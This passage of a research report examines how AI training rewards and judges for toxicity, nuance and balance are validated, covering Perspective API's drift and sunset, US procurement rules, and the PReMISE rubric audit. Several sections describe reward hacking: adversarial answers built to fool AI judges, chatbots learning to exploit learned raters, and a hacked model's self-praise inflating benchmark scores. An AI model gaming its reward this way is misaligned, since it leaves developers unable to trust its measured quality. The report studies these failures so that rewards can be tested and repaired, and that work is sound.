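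1. A research team uses the classifier's verdicts as labels to train and test new classifiers. One that has learned to flag the phrase every time matches all 1,000 labels and scores 100% on these comments. One that can tell teasing from abuse matches only the 100 abusive comments, so it scores 10%.
2. A developer uses the original classifier to filter training data, which removes all 1,000 comments. A model trained on the remaining text hardly ever writes the phrase.
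3. The developer compares this model with one trained on the unfiltered text, again using the original classifier. Each model writes 10,000 answers:

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive answers, without the phrase | 100 | 100 |
| Friendly answers with the phrase | 200 | 0 |
| Toxicity according to the classifier | 3% | 1% |
| Toxicity according to people | 1% | 1% |

The filter seems to have cut toxicity by two-thirds, although both models produce the same amount of abuse. The developer has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the classifier that classified the phrase correctly was already eliminated in step 1.

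In practice, developers also combine Perspective with other filters, and human labels at any of the three steps would reveal the mistake. When Welbl and colleagues collected human labels for their filtered models, people judged most of the high-scoring text harmless. There is good evidence that researchers reused the tool in this circular way, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about the loop rest on qualitative evidence and their literature search. Nobody has measured how much the loop enlarged any particular error.

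AI judges can create the same loop. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro both to define the political midpoint and to score their model during training, but broke the loop by using GPT-5.5 to judge the result. If they had also used Gemini to judge the result, an error in where it placed the midpoint could have shown up as an improvement.

### Scores that changed after publication

A shared tool should at least make results comparable, but only if it stays the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested this by sending old texts through Perspective again. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Its makers had used Perspective to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a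 continuation. They published their scores in September 2020. By February 2023 the same sentences scored much lower:

| Toxicity score | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 of the prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but the fall in their published counts, from 21,744 to 11,676, is 46%.

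They then rescored the stored output of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard where each model had continued the same 1,000 prompts five times. HELM had kept each model's score from when it joined. The rescoring, in April 2023, changed the main toxicity figure for 13 models, which altered 24 of the 37 ranks. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% toxic to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B fell two places even though its own score did not change.

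The ranking was so unstable partly because many models had nearly the same score. The least toxic models barely moved, so a developer choosing between the best and the worst would have made the same decision. But HELM had been running for only about six months, and a leaderboard that has been up for years could mix many more versions.

The drift also favoured newer research, because a new method gets an unearned lead when a lenient version of the classifier scores it and a strict version scored its competitors. The paper introducing UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, compared its scores with older methods' scores taken from a 2021 paper. Each method had continued the same prompts 25 times, and the measure was the highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts. When one version of the classifier rescored all the methods, within months of UDDIA's publication, UDDIA's figure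 dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' figures also fell, and UDDIA looked worse relative to them than it had in the published comparison.

These results don't show which version was better. Slurs change, and Jigsaw had publicised Perspective's false alarms on identity terms, so some of the fall may reflect corrections. A classifier that never changed would keep its old mistakes. Jigsaw could have avoided the conflict by numbering its versions and keeping the old ones available, so researchers could use the current version for new work and an earlier one for comparisons.

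### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and won't directly help users move to another tool. The reasons it gives are that AI has advanced, demand for a standalone toxicity tool has fallen, and its mission has changed.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 77 datasets and benchmarks. They submitted about 6.2 million records between May and August 2026 and got scores for 5.9 million of them. Most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets. Developers of a future classifier can use the archive to see where their scores differ from Perspective's, but nobody can use it to score new texts or to recover the version of Perspective that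 produced the 2020 figures.

The archive also covers only Perspective's six main scores (toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat). It leaves out the experimental scores for nuance, reasoning, curiosity, compassion and respect. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, researchers can't test whether the 0.9 correlation between nuance and reasoning in chatbot answers came from the answers or from the classifier.

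Many users will replace Perspective with a language model. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have already recommended this to people who used its Perspective plugin. It has a clear advantage, since a forum's moderators can write their own definition of toxicity and change it when it works badly. But Hartmann and colleagues find the old problems in the likely successors:

| Successor | Remaining problem |
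|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | Its training data came from Jigsaw's competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition. It covers seven languages |
| OpenAI's moderation service | It is free, like Perspective, with a fixed set of 13 categories. OpenAI can replace the model behind the name "latest" |
| Open guard models such as Llama Guard | The user supplies the definition in a prompt, and users rarely keep track of prompt versions |

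General AI judges can fail in both of the last two ways, because the company may change the model and the user may change the prompt. Different rubrics also don't guarantee independent errors if the same few models apply them. All nine language models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested had a lower threshold than the median human rater for calling a comment hateful, so a developer who switched from one to another would have kept that bias. A developer who downloads an open model and saves the exact prompt can at least repeat a measurement years later, which Perspective users could not be sure of doing.

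### What happens if everyone uses the same few rubrics

More than a billion people now use AI, and a handful of companies write the rubrics that shape most of what they read. Using several independent measures makes it less likely that every model will lose the same document. Suppose ten developers each mistakenly filter out 20% of documents containing angry but accurate testimony. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten lose a given document is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same classifier, the chance is one in five. Each model loses the same amount in both cases, but with a shared classifier, a reader can't find the missing testimony by asking a different model.

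In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave many models open-ended requests, and models from different companies often gave very similar answers. Training on human preferences may contribute. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with and without a model's help. Essays written with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, were more alike than essays people wrote alone, but essays written with the base GPT-3 model were not. Neither study isolated the effect of rewarding nuance or balance. Models could also converge because developers train them on much the same web pages or on other models' output.

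The evidence on human language is thinner. Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that academic speakers on YouTube used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release, but some of them may have been reading scripts it had helped to write. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the loss of diversity came from the model's contributions, and the text people contributed themselves was as varied as before. Picking up a word is a much smaller change than coming to think that every good argument needs a paragraph for the other side. It is plausible that people will absorb a chatbot's standard of balance, but this remains a conjecture.

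*Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a different way for a measure to spread. Nguyen observes that people's values are often rich and hard to put into words. Institutions offer simplified versions, usually numbers, because people can understand a number without knowing the context it came from. People then begin to reason with the simplified version instead of their own. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about the steps, and keep walking on an injured foot to reach the day's total.

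With reward hacking, people still want the quality the score is meant to measure and can complain when they don't get it. Value capture narrows their idea of the quality to what the score measures, so they stop noticing that anything is missing. For example, a company might want its model to be fair to people of all political views, adopt an even-handedness percentage to track progress, and end up defining fairness as a score of 99%.

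Nguyen's argument is philosophical, and no study has tested it on AI developers. The history of Perspective is the closest thing to a test. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the field's working definition of toxicity became one system's threshold, and they cite studies of hate speech and political incivility that used the toxicity score without mentioning that it measures something else. But the same field produced the 18 critiques in their review and most of what is known about Perspective's errors. Many researchers may have used the score because it was convenient, without believing it measured what they cared about.

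### The case for a shared standard

Those critiques are also an argument for shared measures. Jigsaw released training data, technical papers and its own bias tests, and ran a public competition to fix the problem with identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because of this openness, and that the amount of criticism doesn't show it was worse than tools nobody can inspect. They also cite a 2025 study in which Perspective did very badly at detecting hate speech in a realistic sample of tweets, but still better than the academic models it was compared with.

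When companies share a classifier, one audit covers all of them, and one correction can reach them all. If fifty companies each used a private classifier, outsiders would have to discover the same bias against a dialect fifty times, and most of the companies wouldn't let them look. Users can also hold a company to a published definition of balance, which they can't do with an internal one.

These benefits come mainly from publishing the standard and very little from everyone running the same program. Several groups could publish separate classifiers for one written definition, and disagreements between them would show where the definition is vague or a classifier is wrong. Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor, including that no tool should both label training data and grade the models trained on it. They also want independent ownership, numbered versions and funding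 from several institutions. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it handed Dynabench, a testing platform, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it. But Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what a successor would cost, and maintenance is usually needed long after research grants end.

### Governments as buyers of neutrality

The United States government has begun to set its own standard through its contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers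 may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

This definition has obvious gaps as a standard for measurement. The only dogma it names is one that conservatives oppose, and the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among that dogma's concepts. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly a question of evidence, so an accurate summary of the research could satisfy the first principle but appear to breach the second. The order also doesn't specify which standard applies: equal treatment, mention of opposing views, a political midpoint or approval from both sides. However, it lets companies comply with the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations, and it directs officials to avoid being over-prescriptive.

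The detailed guidance came on 11 December 2025 from Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must put them into new contracts for language models, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. At a minimum, they must ask the seller for four things:

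- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

None of these has to include a test of neutrality. An agency that wants more can ask for the methods and results of the seller's own bias tests, and the guidance gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. This example comes close to defining balance as equal treatment, but it is only a suggestion.

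Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation carries some of the same risk as Perspective's loop, since one company can choose the traits it trains for, design the test and pick the judge. Publishing the prompts, as Anthropic did, lets outsiders check the evaluation. Political pressure explains some, but not all, of what companies do about balance. Anthropic began training for even-handedness more than a year before the order, according to a correction in Roytburg (2025), *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*.

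By late 2026, some agencies were applying the principles more firmly than others. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) had issued guidance to put them into its purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, drafted a clause that met strong opposition. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft. Objections ranged from its treatment of open-source AI to the "unbiased AI principles". EPIC, a privacy group, and its coalition partners argued that testing models against an undefined standard of neutrality would let an administration pressure developers for political ends.

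The GSA then softened the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a policy that the GSA can withdraw. The law firm Wiley expected a formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

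The Pentagon issued firmer guidance the next day. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), it told its buyers in a memo that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, and gave them template language for enforcing both principles, which they can adapt to the purchase. Vought's guidance also remains in force and will expire in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

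EPIC's objection still applies to part of the GSA's final clause. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and to suspend a model at any time. An outside test could correct for sellers grading themselves if officials publish the definition and the method. If they settle on a single automated score, every company that wants federal contracts will have a reason to train its models towards it, and the public will also get the effects of that training from companies that sell them the same model.

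## How to test and repair a signal before training on it

A developer who plans to reward a chatbot for nuance can find many faults in the nuance score before training, while they are still easy to fix. The score might come, for example, from an AI judge that reads answers to policy questions and rates their nuance from 0 to 10. ValiText, a checklist for researchers who measure social concepts in text, covers much of what the developer should test. Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) introduced it as *ValiTex* after reviewing how researchers validate such measures. Only 9% of the validation steps in the papers they reviewed came with a statement of what kind of evidence the step provided.

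In *ValiText*, Birkenmaier and colleagues (2024) call for three kinds of evidence. Substantive evidence is the theory behind the measure, structural evidence is how the model and its output behave, and external evidence is how the scores relate to independent information such as human labels. They warn that external evidence isn't enough, because a badly biased model's scores can still correlate with that information. Pita objects that the substantive steps only require researchers to argue in advance that a measure should work. Birkenmaier and colleagues also concede that researchers fill in the checklist themselves and may do so in their own favour. The developer therefore needs tests that the score can clearly fail, with pass marks set beforehand.

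### Define nuance and the texts to score

The definition might be that an answer is nuanced if it states a competing view in terms its holders would accept, gives a reason for that view, and explains when its own conclusion might not hold. The population might be English-language chatbot answers of 100 to 600 words to questions about British and American policy on which informed people disagree. Somebody has to list those questions, or the judge will reward false balance.

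Two or more people should then label a small batch by hand. ValiText treats this pilot as optional, but people agree so little on qualities like nuance that it should be compulsory here. Birkenmaier and colleagues point out that if people can't recognise a quality, a program will probably fail too, perhaps by detecting something unrelated.

The checklist also covers the level at which to measure. A judge that scored each sentence and averaged the results would mark down an answer that gave each side its own paragraph. The choice of model also matters. The 2023 framework left out closed services such as Perspective API and ChatGPT because their owners can change them without anyone noticing. The 2024 version covers prompted language models, and a developer who uses one should save the weights or at least stick to a single version.

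### Change one thing at a time

Pita distinguishes questions that detect a quality from questions that separate it from its neighbours. Nuance has several neighbours, including hedging, length, politeness and evasion. The developer can take 50 answers, edit each one in a single respect, and check whether the score moves as the definition says it should:

| Edit | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|
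| Delete the reason given for the competing view | Falls |
| Replace the competing view with a caricature | Falls |
| Delete the conditions under which the conclusion might not hold | Falls |
| Add "this is a complex issue with many perspectives" | No change |
| Repeat the background at greater length | No change |
| Make the tone curt but keep every argument | No change |
| Rewrite in short, plain sentences | No change |

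The "however" counter would fail most of these tests. A judge that passes the top three rows and fails the bottom four detects nuance but also rewards related features, which a model would learn to exploit in training.

Even careful researchers skip such tests. The ValiText website has an example checklist filled in for a well-regarded 2021 study of sexism classifiers. The study tested its classifiers on sexist sentences that had been made harmless by changing a few words. But in the structural part of the checklist, hosted by GESIS, a German social science institute, seven of the ten steps are marked "not provided". These include testing whether small irrelevant edits change the label, whether the classifier separates sexism from similar concepts, and whether it works on other kinds of text.

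### Compare the judge with a slower measure

Trained coders can score a few hundred of the same answers for integrative complexity, the older measure of how well a text recognises and connects different perspectives. Their scores are a better comparison than a second AI judge's, because the coders are less likely to share the first judge's shortcuts.

Suppose the two sets of scores correlate at 0.60. Random error lowers any correlation, and the usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the judge's reliability is 0.90 and the coders' is 0.70, the correlation without random error would be

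0.60 / √(0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 0.76

The remaining gap between 0.76 and 1 reflects a real difference in what they measure. Some of it is expected, since the developer's definition differs from integrative complexity.

Shared sensitivity to length can also produce agreement. Suppose word count correlates at 0.70 with the judge's scores and at 0.50 with the coders'. Among answers of equal length, the judge and coders would then correlate at

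(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.50²)) ≈ 0.40

so a good part of the original 0.60 came from length. This adjustment can overcorrect, because it takes words to explain a second point of view, and an answer may be longer because it is more nuanced. The edited answers are better evidence on that point. The same calculation works for politeness, with people's ratings of tone in place of word count.

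### Test the groups separately

Lind, Schoonvelde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grounding the comparative turn in communications* that researchers who compare texts across languages must show both that a measure captures its concept and that it does so in the same way in each language and case. For the nuance judge, the groups to compare include answers that favour left-wing and right-wing conclusions, answers on British and American topics, and answers in plain and academic English.

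The samples have to be large enough to distinguish a real difference in error rates from chance. For example, people might label 200 plain-English answers and 200 academic ones as nuanced, and the judge might wrongly give low scores to 35% of the plain ones and 20% of the academic ones. This gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With only 20 answers in each group, the standard error would be about 14 points, and the same gap could easily be chance.

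### Attack the score

All these tests use ordinary answers or simple edits, whereas training searches for answers that score well for any reason. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, simulate that search with a deliberate attack. Their framework, developed at Amazon, audits the combination of a rubric and an AI judge on four axes:

- Structural adequacy is whether each criterion measures one behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, has concrete conditions and a clear scope, and can be judged from the prompt and answer.
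- Reliability is whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether rewording the rubric changes the scores.
- Preference fit is whether the rubric applies to the prompts in question and helps a judge predict which of two answers people preferred.
- Adversarial robustness is how hard it is to earn a high score while violating what the criterion is meant to capture.

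For the last of these, one language model reads a criterion and writes an answer designed to score well without meeting it. If the criterion asks for evidence, for instance, the attacker might write something full of citations and technical vocabulary whose claims have no support. The judge then scores the answer from 0 to 10, and a third model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the answer is genuine or an exploit. The Verified Fool Rate is

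VFR = (1/N) Σ 1[score_i ≥ 7] × V_i

where the bracket equals 1 if attack i scores at least 7 and 0 otherwise, and V_i is 1 if the third model calls the answer an exploit. Roy and colleagues used 500 attacks on each criterion.

They audited rubrics from five existing methods and several versions of their own. Four of the existing methods (Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ) derive criteria from data on human preferences, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task. The results are averages over four preference datasets:

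| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Fool rate | Accuracy in predicting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, unrepaired | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired for preferences | 0.50 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
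| PReMISE, repaired against attacks | 0.52 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

No source led on all four axes. Agreement between judges also didn't reliably predict how easily an attacker could fool them. On one dataset, agreement (alpha) was about 0.8 for both AgentEval and Inverse CAI, but their fool rates were 30% and 69% respectively. A low fool rate can also be misleading, because criteria that rarely apply give an attacker little to target but are of little use as a reward. Auto-Rubric has the lowest fool rate in the table, but on one dataset its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts.

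### Two repairs

PReMISE builds its own rubric by asking a language model what distinguishes the preferred answer in each of 1,000 pairs, then merging similar criteria until about 20 remain. Some of these criteria give the two answers in a pair different scores without predicting which one people prefer. For example, the answers in many pairs differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. The preference repair keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer usually scores higher on it.

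This raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, with most of the gain on one of the four datasets. The repair did little more than undo the harm done by the original rubric, because the judges predicted preferences about as well without any rubric. Accuracy averaged 68.7% with no rubric and 68.5% with the repaired one, excluding a setting in which a judge often failed to answer in the required format. A rubric can still be worth having because people can read it and argue about it.

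The repair against attacks rewrites the criteria. A language model studies cases that the judge got wrong and chooses from seven kinds of edit, such as limiting when a criterion applies, listing things not to reward, or capping the score after a serious fault. The researchers keep a new version only if it lowers the fool rate on separate data without costing too much agreement. Applied to nuance, the repair might turn "acknowledges other perspectives" into:

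> The answer states a competing view in terms its holders would accept and gives a reason they hold it. General remarks that the issue is complex or that opinions differ earn no credit. An answer that misrepresents the view scores at most 3.

The repair cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and lowered alpha only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Accepting an alpha of 0.49 lowered the fool rate to about 30%. But the table shows that the two headline improvements come from different rubrics. When Roy and colleagues applied both repairs, the fool rate averaged about 38% and alpha about 0.47, but they don't report accuracy for that version.

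### What a fool rate of 36% means for training

A rate of 36% means that a capable model trying to cheat succeeds about one time in three, not that 36% of ordinary high scores are undeserved. Eight independent attempts at that rate would include at least one success 97% of the time, compared with 99% before the repair. In a training run that samples eight answers to each of thousands of prompts, the repair may delay the discovery of an exploit but can't be relied on to prevent it.

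The average fool rate can also hide a trick that nearly always works. If an attacker used five tricks equally often, and one worked 90% of the time and the others 22.5%, the average would be 36%. Reinforcement learning would favour the trick that worked 90% of the time. A developer should therefore look at the worst trick as well as the average, repair the rubric, and attack it again with a different model. Roy and colleagues haven't tested their repaired rubrics as training rewards.

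The verifying model makes mistakes. Three people also labelled 42 of the answers it checked. It called 22 of them exploits, and the human majority agreed on 16 of those and found three more that it had missed. If those error rates held for all the attacks, the true fool rate after the repair would be about 31%, but 42 answers are too few to be sure.

Human preference is also a questionable standard for a nuance score. Some people prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that explains the other side's best argument. If enough raters did, the preference repair would drop the criterion that the developer's definition requires. Roy and colleagues say their method isn't meant for objectives that should override preferences, such as safety rules, and nuance may be another such objective. The developer could instead keep the criteria that match the trained coders' judgements, which at least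 follow the written definition.

### Check with people while the model trains

People should keep checking the answers during training, because the model will start writing kinds of answers that didn't exist when the developer tested the judge. For example, every 50 steps, raters could compare the current and original models' answers to the same 100 questions, without knowing which model wrote which. They should rate nuance by the written definition, and also rate accuracy and usefulness, since the warmth experiment showed that training on one quality can damage another. The sample should include the highest-scoring answers, because the judge is most likely to have overrated those.

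With 100 pairs, if the models were equally nuanced, raters would prefer the current one in about 40 to 60 of them, so the test can reveal only a large change. The developer should decide in advance when to stop training, for instance if the judge's score rises over two checks while raters prefer the current model less often. The developer should then test the final model with new questions and new raters.

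### Rewards from people who usually disagree

Another approach is to stop inferring nuance or balance from the text and reward answers that people on different sides approve of. The largest working example is Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Users write notes and others rate how helpful they are. As Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described in *Birdwatch* (2022), an algorithm models each rating as

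rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is a constant, i_u is how generous user u is, i_n is how helpful note n is, and f_u and f_n are positions on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. The product f_u × f_n captures the support a note gets because it suits a rater's side. The algorithm normally requires i_n to reach about 0.40 before X shows the note to everyone.

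Suppose 80 left-leaning users (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning ones (f_u = 1) rate two notes. All the left-leaning users and none of the right-leaning ones find note A helpful, while 70% of each group find note B helpful. A simple vote favours A, by 80% to 70%. If μ is 0.2 and all the users are equally generous, the model fits A with i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5, and B with i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0. Only B passes. The real algorithm also shrinks these numbers towards zero, i_n more than f_n, which makes it harder for a partisan note to pass. The aim resembles Stray's maximum equal approval, but nobody has to define the sides in advance.

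*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes letting language models write notes alongside people and training the models on the ratings, which it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. People would still decide which notes appear. *Supernotes* (2024) had already tried something similar. A language model combined existing notes into many candidates, and a second model, trained on past ratings, picked the one that a diverse group would probably find helpful. Participants preferred the chosen note to the best existing note about 75% of the time.

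The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to group discussion (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

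With jury learning, a developer explicitly chooses whose judgments to use. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model on toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues to predict how individual raters would label a comment. A developer specifies the jury's makeup, such as six men and six women, and the system selects matching raters from the data, predicts each one's rating and takes the median. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the labels changed. To judge balance, a developer could specify equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a policy, but the model would need to be trained on ratings of balance.

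The main objection to all three is that approval doesn't show that a statement is true. Two groups can share a mistake, or approve of a statement because it is too vague to offend either. Community Notes has a fairly good record of avoiding shared mistakes. In a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of notes about Covid vaccines and found about 97% of them accurate. But true notes often fail to win support from both sides. *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which users had written accurate notes, and found that 74% of the posts never had a note shown to all users. A model trained on the ratings could learn to avoid true statements that don't win support from both sides. It could also learn to sound convincing to raters who don't check its sources, a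 risk that the 2025 proposal acknowledges.

Real ratings arrive slowly, so a developer who needs thousands of rewards an hour will usually train a model to predict them, as was done for *Supernotes*, the Habermas Machine and jury learning. That model responds to features of the text like any other classifier, so a chatbot can learn to exploit it, which is the problem these systems seem to avoid when they use real ratings. Cross-party approval is a good test of whether an answer treats people fairly, but the developer also needs a separate check on accuracy and should multiply the two scores, as Phan and colleagues did with balance and helpfulness.

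### Does a useful reward have to be valid?

A developer short of time might skip most of this, train on the score and see whether the model improves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, offer some support for that view. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, using AI judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. The judges gave either a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or a rating from 0 to 10. Three larger models supplied the reference verdicts for measuring the judges' accuracy, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained models:

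| Judge used in training | Accuracy with ratings instead of true/false | Comparisons in which ratings trained the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (Qwen2.5-3B) | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
| Larger (GPT-OSS-20B) | Lower in all 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

The larger judge became less accurate with ratings but trained better models, probably because the training method compares eight answers to the same question and learns only from differences in their rewards. If two answers fully meet two of three equally weighted criteria and one of them also half-meets the third, true-or-false verdicts give both a reward of 0.67, while ratings can give the better one 0.83. About a quarter to two-fifths of answer pairs tied with true-or-false verdicts.

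The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. With the larger judge, ratings raised the final grades by only about 0.01 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues also calculated accuracy differently for the two formats. They compared true-or-false verdicts with a majority vote, but compared ratings with an average rating and gave partial credit for near misses, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from the formula. Ratings also made verdicts more stable in seven of eight settings, and stability is part of a judge's quality.

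In their other experiments, accuracy and usefulness were more closely linked. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings and led to the better model in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in 5 of 8 settings and led to the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons.

Some errors in a reward don't matter. A judge that gives every answer two points too many trains a model the same way as a correct judge. But a developer can only call a reward useful after a valid measurement of the trained model. Zhang and colleagues' judges and final grader followed the same kind of written criteria, and all their reference labels came from AI models. If a nuance judge and the final grader both gave higher scores to stock caveats, the reward would look useful for the same reason that self-praise raised a hacked model's score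 on Arena-Hard.
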